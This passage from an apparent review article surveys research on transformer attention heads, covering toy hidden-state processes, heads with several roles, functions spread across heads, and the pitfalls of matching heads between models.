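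The same models passed through an earlier stage in which the second-layer heads worked as induction heads, using the pairing shown in the sequence. Singh and colleagues copied the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier versions of the model. This restored the earlier behaviour, except in versions from the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, whose heads attended to the previous token in the earlier stage and to the current token later. Two snapshots of one training run can therefore have matching second-layer heads that take part in different strategies. Comparing weights would pair these heads correctly, but a behavioural test for induction might not.

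### Evidence that fades at a known rate

The most exact predictions about heads come from data generated by processes with hidden states. Mess3 is an artificial process with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, stays where it is with probability $1-2x$, and emits a token that gives partial information about the state.

Suppose a token raises the probability of one state from its average of 1/3 to $1/3 + \delta$. One step later, that state has probability

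$$(1-2x)\left(\tfrac13 + \delta\right) + x\left(\tfrac23 - \delta\right) = \tfrac13 + (1-3x)\,\delta .$$

Each step multiplies the weight of a token's evidence by $\lambda = 1-3x$, the decay rate, so after $n$ steps $\lambda^n$ of the original weight remains. With $x = 0.15$, $\lambda$ is 0.55, and a token three steps back keeps about a sixth of its original weight.

An ideal observer combines old and new evidence step by step, and what a new token adds depends on the belief so far. Attention can't do this because it can only add up contributions that each depend on one earlier position (Simplex, 2025). In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out that, under this restriction, a layer should start from the average belief and add each token's evidence, multiplied by $\lambda^n$. In the one-layer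 models they trained, attention depended almost entirely on distance and fell off at the predicted rate, and the OV circuit wrote a different direction for each of the three tokens. The MLP layer then transformed the sum into something close to the ideal beliefs.

If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the rate is negative. The process then tends to leave its current state, so evidence for a state becomes evidence against it one step later and for it again after two. A single head can't reproduce this alternation, because its attention weights are never negative and the OV circuit writes a given token's evidence with the same sign at every distance. Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head models represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed this. The two heads wrote in opposite directions, one covering even distances and the other odd ones, and the difference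 between their contributions followed the alternating curve. This function needs two heads because of the sign constraint rather than superposition or spare copies.

### How many heads two processes need

Two such processes can run side by side, with each visible token standing for a pair of hidden ones. The model receives only "token 7" and has to learn that the data has two independent parts, or factors. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this with five factors and 432 combined tokens. Representing beliefs about all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each factor would take two dimensions per factor, or ten in total. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' activations fell to about ten, compared with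 135 for beliefs about the combinations. The factors lay in orthogonal subspaces, meaning that the directions used for one were perpendicular to those used for the others.

Such a tidy representation might lead one to expect a separate set of heads for each factor. Simplex made a different prediction, publicly and before running the experiments. For two independent Mess3 processes, the number of heads should depend on the two decay rates:

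| Decay rates | Heads predicted | Proposed division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | One head serves both processes |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | One head for each process |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | One head for 0.7, and two for −0.3 |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | One head shared by both, and another for odd distances |

The requirement behind these numbers can be written as an equation. Let $a_h(n) \ge 0$ be the attention that head $h$ gives to a token $n$ positions back. Let $c_{hk}$ be the strength with which the head writes that token's evidence about process $k$, where a negative number reverses the evidence. Apart from the softmax's rescaling near the start of a text, the layer needs

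$$\sum_h c_{hk}\, a_h(n) = \lambda_k^{\,n} \quad \text{for both processes and every distance } n \ge 1 .$$

When both rates are 0.7, a single attention pattern $0.7^n$ satisfies this condition for both processes. The head therefore has two unrelated roles, and its OV circuit writes the two kinds of evidence into separate subspaces.

One head can't be enough when the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. At distances 1 and 2, the first process needs weights of 0.7 and 0.49 and the second needs 0.3 and 0.09, and neither pair is a multiple of the other.

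Rates of 0.7 and −0.7 need only two heads because the two curves are equal at even distances and opposite at odd ones. One head with the pattern $0.7^n$ can write evidence about both processes. A second head attends only at odd distances and writes twice as much evidence about the process with the negative rate, with the sign reversed. That process receives $0.7 - 1.4 = -0.7$ at distance 1 and 0.49 at distance 2, as required. Mess3 can't produce this case because $x$ is at most 1/2, so the rate never falls below −0.5, but rates of 0.4 and −0.4 would test the same idea.

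The prediction of three heads for 0.7 and −0.3 is less secure. It follows if the head for the positive process does nothing else, since the negative one then needs two heads of its own. But the equation allows a solution with two heads. Give one the pattern $0.7^n$ and the other the pattern $0.7^n + (-0.3)^n$:

| Distance | Head with $0.7^n$ | Head with $0.7^n + (-0.3)^n$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
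| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.316 | −0.027 |

Every attention weight is positive, the first pattern serves the positive process, and the difference between the two patterns serves the negative one. The model would need a third head if the negative curve faded more slowly than the positive one, as with rates of 0.3 and −0.4. Any mixture that included the negative curve would then drop below zero at some distance, and attention weights can't be negative, so two heads couldn't produce both curves in long texts. Training a two-head model on rates of 0.7 and −0.3 would show whether gradient descent finds the mixed solution or the model performs worse for lack of a third head.

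Simplex's announcement gives no results. Piotrowski and colleagues' experiments support one part of the prediction, that a single process with a negative rate needs two heads, but they did not train on pairs of processes. The ICML study trained on several independent processes and found that the decay rates and the number of available heads both affect how the computation is divided among heads. This is consistent with the idea behind the prediction but does not confirm the four counts.

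### Separate factors, shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines whether models that keep independent factors in orthogonal subspaces also update them with separate heads. It finds that they do not always do so. Some heads specialise in one factor, some combine with others to update a single factor, and some contribute to several at once. The study explains that correct predictions constrain only the sum of what the heads write about each factor, as in the equation above.

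Take the rates 0.7 and 0.3, and two models with two heads each. In model 1, one head has the pattern $0.7^n$ and writes only about the first process, and the other has $0.3^n$ and writes only about the second. In model 2, head P has the pattern $0.7^n$, while head Q's pattern is the average of the two curves:

| Distance | P | Q | 2Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
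| 3 | 0.343 | 0.185 | 0.027 |

P writes evidence about the first process and subtracts evidence about the second, while Q writes evidence about the second with double strength. Both models therefore end up with the right evidence about each process. But ablating P disturbs the evidence about both processes, and Q's attention pattern fades at neither rate, so model 2 looks muddled when its heads are inspected one at a time. A comparison of attention patterns would match P perfectly with model 1's first head and miss P's second role.

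The two models agree closely but not exactly. The softmax rescales each head's weights by an amount that depends on the length of the text, so Q's pattern can't equal the average of the two curves at every length. This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' theorem that exactly equal layers have matching heads. The small difference near the start of a text may still have little effect or be corrected by the MLP layer.

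For such arrangements, the ICML study introduces *effective subspace attention*, a scalar that combines the attention patterns with the OV circuits' routing to measure how much a position contributes to a given subspace through all the heads together. The column 2Q − P is a simple example. It is the sum of each head's attention multiplied by the signed strength with which that head writes about the second process. For model 1, the same calculation gives $0.3^n$ from one head alone. Piotrowski and colleagues had similarly multiplied the attention of each of their two heads by the length of the vector it writes. By subtracting one product from the other, they recovered the alternating curve that neither head showed alone.

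According to the ICML study, the arrangement a model learns depends on the decay rates, the number of heads and the course of training. The decay rates and number of heads limit the possible arrangements, so if there are fewer heads than a clean division requires, some must be shared. Within those limits, models with many different divisions may predict almost equally well, and which one is learned then depends on the course of training. In the theoretical model of Sagitova and colleagues, where the correct directions are also known, all heads start unspecialised, then align with different directions one after another. Two models stopped at different points during such a process would have different numbers of specialised heads, even if both were approaching the same solution.

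### From small models to language models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce shared heads even when the data has independent parts and the model represents them separately. A head that can't be interpreted is therefore poor evidence that a model's computation is disorderly.

How often this happens in language models is unclear. The models trained on Mess3 attend by distance, whereas many of the heads researchers study in language models, including induction heads, choose tokens by content. Piotrowski and colleagues add that their data, unlike natural language, allows every possible sequence of tokens, and that deeper models probably involve further interactions between heads. When Shai and colleagues used data whose factors were not fully independent, the models still began with separate representations but gradually used more dimensions during training. The parts of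 natural language are surely not independent, so the clean subspaces that make effective subspace attention easy to apply in a toy model may be blurred or hard to find.

The results on the number of heads are also hard to apply to language models. He and colleagues saw sharing when there were few heads relative to tasks. A language model has many more heads than these toy models, but it also has an unknown and probably enormous number of jobs. The count depends on how one divides the jobs, and the skip-trigram analysis got that division wrong.

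Small models may be more useful for testing methods than for predicting what language models contain. Researchers can train several refits on processes with known decay rates and work out in advance which curves the heads must jointly produce. A sound matching method should then report that the refits agree on each factor, whether or not their heads match one-to-one. A method that reports a mismatch between models 1 and 2 above would be hard to trust on a language model, where nobody can check its answer. Evidence that heads compute jointly in language models is still indirect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's query and key weights into pieces and finds that most of them extend over every head in the layer, but counts this as only weak evidence of joint computation.

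## Single heads with several roles in language models

Researchers infer what a head in a language model does from the texts on which it matters, the outputs its weights favour, or how removing it harms the model's performance. They have used these methods to find heads with clearly unrelated roles. The methods give different estimates of how common such heads are, and some heads that seem to have many roles may have a single one that researchers described too narrowly.

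### Succession and acronyms in one head

A successor head promotes the next item in an ordered sequence. When it attends to "Monday", it makes "Tuesday" more likely. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models. They tested each head's OV circuit on eight kinds of sequence, such as numbers, months and letters. A head passes if it ranks the correct successor above every other item of the same sequence for more than half of the tokens.

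Succession is mostly one job rather than eight, because the model seems to represent a token's place in its sequence in much the same way for every kind of sequence. Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the last digit of a number from the token representations that Pythia-1.4B's successor head takes as input. They then applied it to the other sequences, where "February" counts as 2, and it was right for 94 of 102 tokens. They could also change what the head promoted by swapping one digit's direction for another's, although this failed for days and letters.

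The same head, known as L12H0 (layer 12, head 0), does other things too. Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from Pythia's training text and measured the head's effect on each prediction by replacing its output with its average. They sorted the predictions that the head improved into four behaviours:

| Behaviour | When a prediction counts |
|---|---|
| Succession | The correct token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attends to most |
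| Acronym | The correct token is an acronym, and its last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token (as with "OSD" and "Defense") |
| Copying | The correct token has occurred before and is among the five most-attended tokens |
| Greater-than | The correct token isn't a successor but comes later in the sequence than one of the five (as with "third" and "first") |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement. The other three behaviours together accounted for about a third, and 28.7% fitted none of the four.

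The evidence for some of these roles is weaker than for others. Copying almost disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where L12H0 supported the correct token more than any other head did. The greater-than behaviour may be a side effect of succession, because the head's OV circuit generally favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones. No obvious rule covers the remaining two roles, succession and acronyms. Gould and colleagues point out that both can arise in the same context, since either "Second" or "FLC" could follow a mention of "the First Limited Corporation".

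The succession test could identify a counterpart to L12H0 in GPT-2 or Llama-2, but it would not show whether that counterpart also completes acronyms. A model could instead use separate heads for the two tasks.

### Two surveys with very different counts

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an inspection of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and estimates that about 90% of them do at least two tasks. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's output, with the vectors of its 12 heads joined end to end. Each direction $d_i$ in the resulting dictionary, usually called a feature, therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head. The researchers took the relative length of a slice as a measure of how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$:

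$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If all heads contributed equally, each would score 1/12. For each head, an annotator looked at the texts that activated its ten highest-scoring features. If all ten features were closely related, the head became a candidate for having a single role. Fourteen heads qualified, and the other 130 make up the 90%.

The researchers checked one of the 130 heads without using the autoencoder. Two of the top features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) looked unrelated. One promoted a digit that had appeared earlier, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/8". The other promoted the base64-encoded strings of letters and digits that end some web addresses. The researchers wrote artificial texts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. This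 confirms that the head takes part in both, although the comparison covered only one layer and did not test whether the head uses different directions for the two.

The 90% estimate could be too low or too high. The researchers say that ten features are not enough to prove that a head has one role, since a rarer role may not appear among them, so they may have undercounted heads with several roles. They also say that they may have missed single-role heads, either because the common pattern was too abstract to see in a small sample or because the autoencoder had learned misleading features. All the judgements of relatedness were subjective. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting those as single-role heads would lower the estimate to 85%. The result also depends on how broadly a role is described. All ten features of head 5.10 promoted words that suited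 the current topic, but the topics were unrelated, so the annotator gave the head several roles. It would have had one role if the annotator had described it as "promotes words that suit the topic".

The autoencoder itself may also inflate the count. Luger and colleagues explain that each autoencoder feature writes along a single direction, so the autoencoder splits a job with many possible outputs, such as copying or succession, across many features. An annotator can easily regroup these features when they all involve induction, but may not recognise that they share a more abstract job.

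Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, get a much lower count by a method that requires no sample texts. Their method, MAPS, combines a head's OV circuit with the model's input embedding $E$ and output matrix $U$:

$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

The entry of $M$ for tokens $s$ and $t$ indicates how strongly the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. Elhelo and Geva compiled lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, adjective to comparative and English to French. For most relations, they counted a head as implementing the relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the second token was among the ten that the head promotes most for the first. They used the top 25 for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They also counted heads that suppress the second token.

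Elhelo and Geva grouped the relations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Among the heads with at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in two Llama-3.1 models. The share generally fell as models grew, which might mean that larger models have room for more specialised heads. But the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models had the same share, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that the Llama-3.1 architecture, in which groups of heads share keys and values, may be responsible.

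These percentages are consistent with the 90%. MAPS can find only the relations on its list, and it can't detect roles that depend on position or on where the head attends, because it ignores the QK circuit. It also works poorly in early layers. Two unrelated roles within one category aren't counted either. On the other hand, relations from two categories may reflect a single role. For example, a head that promotes words with similar meanings might score on both synonyms and translation.

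Ablations support the individual labels. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing the heads for comparatives reduced accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but also reduced accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%. Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks that shared few heads with the target relation, so some of the removed heads may have roles that MAPS did not detect. General damage from removing many heads at once could also explain the drop on control tasks.

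The scores predict some behaviours on real prompts better than others. In Llama-3.1 8B, the country-to-capital score correlated at 0.85 with what heads promoted on short test prompts, whether or not the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could also attend to the other tokens. Elhelo and Geva take this drop as a sign that a head may switch operations depending on context.

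### Different descriptions of head 9.9

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small has received several descriptions, each based on a different kind of evidence. It became known through indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads that John and Mary went somewhere and that John then gave something to someone, and must supply the name "Mary". Researchers classed 9.9 as a name mover, a head that attends to the name that occurs only once and copies it. The feature survey of GPT-2 small described it more broadly, as copying that usually involves names, with some induction, and listed it among the heads that may have a single role. Using MAPS, Elhelo and Geva also identified the known name movers as heads that copy names, but they report additional functions for every head that the earlier circuit studies had named.

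These findings are compatible with either a single job, such as copying whichever earlier token the context favours, or several. Even within the original task, a name mover may not always work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues in which a name-mover head carried entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates while still moving names. Someone looking for 9.9's counterpart in another model could find one head using sentences about John and Mary and a different head using repeated random tokens.

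### Several roles or one role described too narrowly

Two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, examined in Anthropic's HeadVis study, help to separate these possibilities. Earlier work had attributed a narrow function to each. Luger and colleagues then looked at what the heads did on a broad sample of text.

The first is an early-layer head that helps track line width. It attends from a line break to the previous one and computes the line's length with help from character-counting heads in the layer before. On ordinary text, when the tokenizer has split a long word, the head also often attends from the later piece to the earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret". When the tokenizer has split a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" to "1". These three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined.

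To check whether the head itself processes the three cases differently, Luger and colleagues collected its query, key and output vectors on the token pairs where it wrote most strongly. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. For all three types of vector, the cases formed separate clusters. They treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, because directions with high variation may not affect the attention scores.

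The head's behaviours on split words and split years could be grouped as joining pieces that the tokenizer separated, but a general rule of that kind would not predict which years the head responds to. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits 1987 to 1999 in the same way. This cut-off had not been apparent from the attention patterns or the features, which shows that even a well-supported list of roles can be wrong about the limits of a role.

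The second head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It was active on tasks as different as classifying a text's sentiment and continuing a dialogue between two speakers, and each task involved different features. It might well have counted as a head with many roles under the GPT-2 survey's method.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one role. In all the examples they analysed, the OV circuit copied the content stored at the attended token. The QK circuit always seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content. They also checked which features the head's key weights place close to the "correct answer" feature, and the closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content. These features are almost perpendicular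 to one another in the residual stream, so the head itself brings them together. In the same test on the line-width head's year feature, all the neighbours were about years.

The neighbours' common theme is better evidence than their closeness, because chance would not produce it. Closeness alone would be weak evidence because the dictionary has ten million features, which a head compresses into far fewer dimensions. Even if the features pointed in random directions in a head with 128 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of any one of them would have a cosine similarity above 0.4.

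In a third case, there is clear evidence that a head has a single general role. Luger and colleagues found an induction head that works on rhyme. At the second token of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem. Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound instead of the exact token, and its OV circuit copies the line break as in an ordinary induction head. One rule, induction with sounds in place of tokens, explains both how the head repeats phrases and how it ends rhyming lines, which a researcher might list as separate behaviours.

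Together, these cases suggest a way to test whether a head has several roles:

| Check | Result expected from one general role | Result expected from several roles |
|---|---|---|
| Compare features after the head's query and key weights | Features from different cases come close together | Each case stays separate |
| Compare what the head writes | The same operation in every case | Operations with no common rule |
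| Try new inputs | The head responds to new cases that the general rule predicts | It responds only within the limits of each listed role |
| Remove the directions used in one case | The other cases suffer too | The other cases survive |

The first two checks can disagree. L12H0 writes successors in one case and acronyms in another, so it probably has two roles even if its query and key weights turn out to treat the two cases alike. The last check is the most direct because it intervenes on part of a head, but Luger and colleagues have not yet done this for the line-width head. Their proposal to replace that head with several single-purpose ones would be a related test. Both tests need a way to choose the parts, and one candidate is to split the head along its singular directions, which a later section describes.

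The third check is the main obstacle for the answer-selection head. Luger and colleagues looked at only a handful of examples and do not have a description precise enough to predict which new texts will activate the head. "Attends to relevant content" could fit almost anything a head does. The idea that this head has a single role remains a guess until someone can state a rule that evidence could contradict.

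### A role that shows up only in constructed sentences

An explanation of a head can pass the third check on artificial text and still be incomplete. Another head in Haiku 3.5 attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, and its attention often looks arbitrary. Luger and colleagues noticed that it seemed to avoid the obviously related name. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid.

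Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, but one city is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20% expected if it ignored where the cities were. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a slightly positive cosine similarity, averaging 0.17. After applying the head's query and key weights, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. The head therefore lowers its attention between places that belong together, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression.

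The rule fitted less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples didn't involve places, and others had no odd one out. One example seemed unrelated to the rule but turned out to be related. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27.

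They conclude that they isolated only part of what the head does with places. Comparing this head with others by which words attend to which would be especially misleading. A head in another model could follow the same rule but attend to different words because that model's earlier heads had stored the information elsewhere.

### Whether a role holds across prompts

A description of a head that is correct on one set of prompts may not apply to another set. Two studies from June 2026 tested different things, although their answers seem opposite.

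*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of simple task: arithmetic, comparison, digit properties, dates, and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged one kind of task more than the others, then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the task from their outputs and whether restoring a head's original output repaired the damage. Many researchers would take these results together as good evidence for a head's role. Quirke then ran a harder test, moving the head's activation into a prompt that asked for a different computation to see whether the model carried out the original one.

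These results can disagree, as they did for clock-time prompts in the model Qwen2.5-7B. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which corresponds to dividing its probability by about 6.5. No other kind of task lost more than 0.486. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activation from a prompt for adding times into one for subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same computation. The activation had carried over something about the prompt in general rather than the instruction to add.

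Quirke reports that eight heads or sets of heads passed the repair test on the prompt's tokens and went on to the transfer test, where none transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not claim that no transferable state exists. The same method did transfer a known task representation into a prompt that left the task open, raising the success rate from 27% to 80%, but that representation could not override an explicit instruction. A head's activation might fail to transfer because it cannot override the prompt's instruction either.

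A failed transfer also does not mean that a head changes its role. Suppose an induction head has just copied "Dursley", and a researcher moves its output into another text. The output contains information about "Dursley", so the second text gets the wrong name. If the researcher left the head alone, it would copy the right token there too. The copying rule is in the head's weights, and the output contains only the result of applying it once.

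Quirke also found a head whose role looked narrower than it was because of the first set of prompts. On those prompts, head L23H12 in the Qwen model had the largest selective effect on arithmetic. When Quirke tested a wider range of generated text, the damage to exact outputs was not specific to arithmetic, and the head seemed to support the answer the model was about to give.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a head's role stays the same when only the words change. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a simple copying task. The model receives a random sequence of words, some other words, and then the start of the sequence again, and it must produce the word that came next in the sequence. They made four versions of the task, with words ranging from rarer to more common, and a fifth with words drawn according to their natural frequency. They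 ran an automated circuit-finding method three times for each version and model, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed considerably, mostly because the search method can leave out different connections each time without much effect on the result. In the largest model, two circuits for the same version shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two circuits for different versions shared 36.6%. When connections appeared in only one version's circuits, 81% to 97% of their benefit to performance carried over to the other versions, and only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three runs. The differences between circuits therefore don't show that the model uses different components for rare and common words.

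The copying heads were much more stable. All five versions contained between 85% and 100% of the mechanism in which previous-token heads supply information to induction heads. To check that their method could detect a real change of mechanism, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The method found different circuits for the two.

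This is good evidence that copying heads still copy when word frequency changes. It provides little evidence about whether they have other functions, because the task was always copying. The circuits also treated each head as a single unit, so the study could not detect a head that used different internal directions for rare and common words. The name movers that Franco and colleagues studied suggest that a head can use different directions when the sentence template varies.

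### How the choice of prompts affects matching

If a head has several roles, the prompts can determine which head in another model looks most like it. Suppose head A handles both succession and acronyms. In a second model, head B handles succession and head C handles acronyms. On texts that require succession, A has a similarity of 0.9 with B and 0.1 with C. On texts that require acronyms, it has 0.1 with B and 0.8 with C. If a fraction $p$ of the test texts requires succession and the rest require acronyms, the average similarities are

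$$\text{A with B: } 0.1 + 0.8p, \qquad \text{A with C: } 0.8 - 0.7p.$$

B is the better match when $p$ is above about 0.47, and C when it is below. With 60% succession texts, B scores 0.58 and C 0.38. With 30%, B scores 0.34 and C 0.59. The heads are the same in both samples. The best score is mediocre in both, so a researcher might conclude that A has no good match, although each of its roles has a close counterpart.

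A large sample of ordinary text doesn't remove the problem, because the most common behaviours dominate the average. Such a sample would contain few multiple-choice questions, so a researcher could learn little from it about whether a proposed counterpart of the answer-selection head also selects answers. If the researcher used only multiple-choice questions, the counterpart might be a specialised head that only selects answers. A wider range of prompts can settle the match for a head with one general role, but for a head with unrelated roles it only changes how much each role counts in the average.

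A researcher can avoid averaging over roles by calculating a separate match for each kind of text, but this requires knowing the roles beforehand, and researchers rarely do. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a partial alternative that needs no list of roles. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculate what a head writes on average when that token is the current one. They also estimate what the head would write in a particular text if it attended according to its averages. The difference between this estimate and what the head actually writes measures how much it depends on the specific context. When they ranked heads by this difference, many heads already known for learning from the prompt were near the top.

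Adler and colleagues' method could show which part of a head's behaviour a match is based on, although they did not match heads between models. Two heads might have nearly the same average output for each token but respond differently to context. An overall similarity score could then pair them because of their similar average outputs, even if only one performed the function the researcher was looking for.

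## Single functions spread over several heads in language models

Researchers who trace how a language model does a task often find several heads that seem to share one job. The best-known examples come from studies of single tasks, and in each of them the individual heads have identifiable roles. More recent methods split whole attention layers into units, many of which span several heads, but some of this sharing may come from the methods rather than the models.

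### Copies, divided cases and sums in known circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) traces the heads that GPT-2 small uses to supply "Mary" in the sentences about John and Mary. Three name movers, including head 9.9, attend to "Mary" and copy it. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, began to copy the name. Wang and colleagues call these backup name movers and list eight.

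On this task, the name movers duplicate one another and the backups are spare copies, though not all of them attend in quite the same way. A retrained model could have four name movers and five backups, or it could rely mainly on a head whose closest counterpart in the original is a backup. Comparing the intact models would probably miss that counterpart, because a backup does little until something else fails.

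*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in GPT-2 small, induction head 5.5 finds the right token even when only one preceding token matches, while induction head 5.1 needs a longer match. As the match grew longer, 5.1's attention to the right token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7, whereas 5.5's started at about 0.7. Head 5.5 therefore covers both short and long matches, and 5.1 adds to it on long ones. In a test with long repeated sequences, the two heads would look like copies.

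Factual recall comes closer to joint computation. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it, whether or not they correctly complete the prompt. Others attend to the relation, here "country", and promote many countries. Suppose the subject heads give two points each to "Italy", "Rome" and "ancient", and the relation heads give two points each to "Italy", "France" and "Spain". "Italy" gets four points, and no other word gets more than two.

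Neither group produces the answer alone, much as in the toy model with four signals and two heads. But each group's function is easy to describe, so a researcher could look for subject heads and relation heads in another model. Heads that use both the subject and the relation, which Chughtai and colleagues call mixed heads, are harder to match. A model that relied on mixed heads could give the same answers without a clear counterpart to either group.

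### Multi-token transcoders

To look for shared units without choosing a task first, Jermyn and colleagues trained what they call multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. A multi-token transcoder learns to reproduce an attention layer's output from the vectors that enter the layer. It had 100,000 units, and each unit works in three steps:

1. It measures how strongly some feature is present at each earlier position $s$. Call this $f_i(s)$ for unit $i$.
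2. It moves these amounts to the current position $t$ with an attention pattern of its own, which is a weighted combination of the original heads' patterns $A_h$. The weights $\alpha_{ih}$ are learned and may be negative.
3. It writes the result along a single direction $d_i$.

The output at position $t$ is therefore

$$y_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_h \alpha_{ih} \sum_{s \le t} A_h(t,s)\, f_i(s).$$

The sum over $h$ also includes an artificial head that attends only to the current position. Units for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these units often had nearly identical weights $\alpha_{ih}$. Another common kind of unit attends to the current token and subtracts the previous one. A single head can't both add and subtract the same feature along the same output direction, because attention weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these units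 are for.

Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each unit could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error, and its units linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. The researchers call these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and ask readers to treat them like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

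The best mixture of heads always fits at least as well as the best single head, because a single head is a mixture in which all but one of the weights are zero. The single-head version may also have been harder to train, since a unit that settles on the wrong head early may not recover. Only the size of the gap in fit can therefore be evidence of shared units, and there is no obvious value to compare it with. One could run the same comparison on an artificial layer in which each function belongs to a single head, where any gap would come from flexibility or training difficulty.

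Even a gap that reflects the model's own organisation can come from heads that are imperfect copies of each other, rather than from superposition. Suppose two induction heads both copy "you". The first gives it a weight of 0.9 in one text and 0.4 in another, and the second gives it 0.5 and 0.8, so their combined weights are 1.4 and 1.2. A unit that adds the two heads' patterns reproduces both totals. A unit tied to the first head produces 0.9 and 0.4, which can't be rescaled to 1.4 and 1.2, so the single-head version needs a second unit and the number of active units doubles. Exact copies would produce no gap, because one head's pattern could replace the other's.

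The links between unrelated tokens suggest joint computation more strongly. A unit tied to one head sends its information wherever that head attends, including places where the head attends for some other reason. If a second head cancels the misplaced information, a mixture can reproduce the cancellation within one unit. However, Jermyn and colleagues do not report how often such links occurred, and they did not trace a case in which one head corrected another.

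### One dictionary for two layers

Jermyn and colleagues looked for sharing across layers by training sparse autoencoders on value vectors, which contain what each head would copy from a position before attention determines where it goes. They trained one autoencoder on the heads in layer 4, one on the heads in layer 10, and one on both layers together, choosing these layers because they had the model's clearest induction heads. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the other two combined. They regard this as significant evidence that attention layers share representations.

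A saving of half is about what one would expect if both layers read the same information. The residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so if a position is marked as French in layer 4 and still carries that mark in layer 10, heads in both layers can read it. A joint dictionary needs one feature for the mark instead of the two that separate dictionaries need. But the two heads might send the information to different places for different purposes. The result is therefore evidence of shared content, which is weaker than evidence that heads in different layers jointly perform a function.

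The researchers' method of combining errors may also have favoured the joint dictionary. They added the two normalised errors and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If each error is a fraction of its own layer's variation, two separate dictionaries with errors of 0.5 get a combined score of 0.71, while a joint dictionary that reproduced both layers just as well would score 0.5. The calculation would be fair if the errors were lengths of error vectors on a common scale, so any bias depends on how the researchers normalised the errors.

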